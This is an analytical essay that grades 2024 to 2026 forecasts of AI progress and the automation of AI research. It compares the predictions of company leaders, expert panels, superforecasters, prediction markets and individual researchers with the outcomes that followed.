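In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei predicted a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, saying, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He gave no probability for either prediction and didn't say whose code he meant.

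Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the prediction a little over seven months later, charitably treating it as a claim about Anthropic alone. A few teams had reached 90%, but across the company the AI share of merged code was more like 50%. Counting every throwaway script would have brought the figure closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the prediction that way. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and when pressed said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

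Anthropic's published figure for mid-2026, more than 80%, doesn't show that the share had reached 90% either. The prediction was therefore at least a month late, and possibly nine months or more. It was further off for the software industry as a whole.

Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence of how fast research was moving. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and AI does 90% of that work without taking any human time. They still have 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original work to do, so they work about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research also guessed that the gain would be below 2×, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader expected at least 4×, but by the same arithmetic, coding would have had to fill about 83% of the engineers' time.

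In the same interview, Amodei also predicted that in two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do remote work that takes people weeks or months. He was 70% or 80% confident. AI research is mostly work of this kind, so this is in effect a forecast of automated research by March 2029 at the latest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set an easier target in an October 2025 livestream, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. He called it "plausible" that "by September of next year, we have an intern-level AI research assistant", and said the same of "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

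OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached the first goal by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI expects an intern to handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI found that its agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, so they probably don't often finish several days' work alone. That makes the achievement look modest, but Altman's prediction counts as correct because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction and sets no success rate. The prediction was also fairly safe, because OpenAI both wrote the definition and did the measuring.

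OpenAI describes the researcher it plans for 2028 as working under human supervision, so the goal is less ambitious than it may sound. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has gone further, giving a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The Redwood post gives a median of about the start of 2032 for a narrower milestone, full automation of research engineering at the leading company, but describes a date before 2029 as plausible.

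Events so far don't settle this disagreement. Clark leaves a 40% chance that 2028 will end without full automation. That outcome wouldn't refute him, but his forecast would score worse than any that put the chance of full automation by then at 50% or less.

### Forecasting what a company will announce

Forecasting a company's risk ratings means predicting both what models will be able to do and how the company will judge them. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people in a survey whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

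The survey's exact autonomy question, preserved in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, was whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation score of Medium or higher on Model Autonomy" (a score before safeguards) by December 31, 2025. The median probability was 65% for that question, 60% for a rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity, and 30% for a rise from Medium to High in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose.

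One way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. The three medians score

(0.35² + 0.40² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the group by, but even people who expected very fast progress were too cautious here.

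The least accurate of these forecasts was on biology. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. Some may also have assumed that OpenAI would avoid reporting a higher risk, which would be an error about the company's behavior rather than the models.

A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The same revision ended the autonomy ratings, but the organizers still resolved the autonomy question as yes. Medium was a low threshold, so the correct forecast is weak evidence about whether models could survive on their own.

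The Metaculus forecast for High self-improvement is the clearest case of a group expecting a ruling later than it came. Its 45 forecasters expected the ruling in about 38 months, but it came after 13. They predicted September 2031 for the Critical level.

Part of the forecasting error may come from how OpenAI interprets its own threshold. A stricter interpretation that gave more weight to its agents' failures at inference code could have delayed the ruling by months with no change in the model, but probably not by two years, given how fast the scores were rising.

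There are far fewer forecasts about Anthropic. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) gave August 2027 for AI R&D-4 and February 2028 for AI R&D-5, but only two people had answered. Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 level, so the first date can no longer be scored. The second can be scored only if Anthropic's current threshold is judged close enough to AI R&D-5.

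METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the acceleration threshold, while Anthropic reported that they had not. Anyone who had bet that Anthropic would report a crossing by then would have lost, even if METR's suspicion was correct. The Metaculus question has this problem, since it asks when a crossing is reported rather than when it happens.

In December 2025, Manifold's play-money market *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* put the chance of Anthropic reaching ASL-4, its stricter tier of safeguards, at 12% before the second half of 2026 and 35% before the second half of 2027. These odds deserve little weight. The market also put the chance at 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half, which is impossible because anything that happens before the earlier date also happens before the later one. Very few people were trading,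 so nobody had corrected the mistake. A model could also reach ASL-4 through its knowledge of weapons, which has no bearing on AI research.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced an AI Digest survey covering benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. One of its AI research questions was about the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test built from problems that had delayed OpenAI's projects. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* gave about even odds of a score above 40%, though the best models of 2025 had scored under 10%.

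OpenAI then stopped using the test. Under the market's rules, the question resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI published no result in 2026. Otherwise, it resolves on the last official score, which may come from a model well behind the current ones. Either way, the outcome will be a poor measure of how good the best models are at research in December.

### Panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 it asked what share of a set of hard programming problems AI would solve, as a sign of whether AI could speed up its own development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2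 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The experts were therefore off by five years, though the test is tiny. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, for a total of three different problems. So GPT-5.2 solved just two that no earlier model had.

The panel made a similar mistake about METR's time horizons in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, which were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches the old trend, but recent models had already been improving faster.

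METR's November results suggest an 80% time horizon of roughly five to seven hours, about 1.5 to 2 times what the panel expected. The median expert expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. At METR's latest doubling time, models would reach it in early 2027.

METR (2025) and the same institute ran a pilot study about the acceleration itself. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The median specialist said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

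The two groups' forecasts converged when they assumed that AI systems would outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely moved, to 20.5%. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected models to saturate it by 2027. That expectation held up well, as the best published score had passed the expert reference solution by November 2025.

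The forecast is still open. The last two-year period that could qualify starts in January 2027, and the pace over that period must average three times the study's 2018 to 2024 baseline. If the pace is double the baseline in January 2027 and climbs steadily, it would need to reach four times the baseline by the end of 2028. METR estimated that Anthropic's current pace was about double, but compared it with the pace in 2024 and 2025 rather than with the study's baseline. The definition also relies on a hypothetical panel of experts comparing the economic value of different models, so resolving the forecast would require convening such a panel or finding a substitute.

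The participants disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Many specialists took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow things down. Because the study had so few participants, it is more useful for showing where the groups disagreed than for its exact percentages.

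### Cotra, Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner

Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for ten specific tasks in January 2026. For five of them, Cotra put the chance that AI would manage the task by the end of the year at 80%, and for the other five at 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored the forecasts as of August 13.

| Field | 80% forecast | Met by August? | 20% forecast | Met by August? |
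|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | No |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | No |
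| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | In spirit |

For the last item, it was unclear whether agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. They had already found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and they have become much better at mathematics since.

Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. A simple count gives a slightly lower figure. The odds imply five successes over the whole year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or three by mid-August at an even pace. AI had achieved three by then if the visual novel counts, or four if the mathematics paper does too, so it was between on schedule and a third ahead.

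None of the ten concerns AI research directly, but the January post on Planned Obsolescence separately gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by December 31, 2026. The threshold is met if firing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. METR found in October that AI working alone could not yet make major advances in the most important parts of training at Anthropic, so it looks very likely that the threshold will not be met in time. That result would be consistent with a 10% forecast.

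By August, Cotra preferred a milestone called "parity", the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human technical staff than its AI agents. Parity is closer to near-full automation than it sounds. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If so, removing the AI would leave about 59% of the current pace. Parity would then arrive once AI alone could sustain that 59%, compared with 75% for near-full automation. Cotra also expects the two milestones to arrive at similar times.

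The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. That was probably too low, given the estimate of 1.7, but it could still turn out right. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 times the old one, and the speedup from AI would be about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

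The earliest of these forecasts is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The essay called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI "researcher/engineer", and predicted an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. Aschenbrenner assumed that computing power and algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold growth) a year. Together they would increase effective compute about tenfold a year, close to the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year.

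The essay's main prediction is hard to grade because "researcher/engineer" could mean either job or both, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Models already do much of an engineer's work at the leading companies, but they don't do a researcher's, and Anthropic found in September that Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its scientists and engineers. The forecast has largely come true if it requires only engineering work by the end of 2027, but it is about to fail if it also requires research work by the start of that year.

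### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The review found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Only company leaders had overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd had also underestimated progress, predicting a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, when models reached 94% by September.

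The panel forecasts and the Metaculus date for High fit this finding, and Amodei's 90% is the kind of miss Todd found among leaders. But the misses aren't independent. If progress sped up unexpectedly in late 2025 and 2026, almost every earlier forecast would look too low for that same reason, so the misses shouldn't be counted as dozens of separate proofs that forecasters are always too cautious.

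For 2025, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was nearly right on RE-Bench (1.1, against a result of 1.13) but too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 81%). Cotra did better than nearly all the respondents but still overestimated almost every benchmark result. In 2026, the errors on benchmarks were mostly underestimates.

Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of who will be right about automation. AI Futures Project found that respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well in the 2025 survey as those who expected it later. People can predict similar scores for the next year and still disagree by decades about when such progress will lead to automated research.

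Revenue is the strongest evidence that forecasters underestimated how useful models would be, as well as how they would score on tests. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, which explains only some of the gap. Customers evidently found the models useful sooner than this fairly bullish group expected. That is at odds with a remark quoted by Epoch AI that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue doesn't show whether models can do research, however.

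In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that rapid gains on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones.

Cotra's ten forecasts show the same divide. AI progress is well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but nobody has seen an agent organize a wedding. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Forecasts about such tasks tend to make progress look faster than it is in the messier parts of research.

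The gap may be narrowing, since METR rates newer models higher than older ones at designing evaluations. Companies can speed up their research without closing the gap, as long as people supply the judgment. Clark's forecast and the stricter reading of Aschenbrenner's require models to supply that judgment themselves, so these two are the most likely to prove too early if the gap persists.
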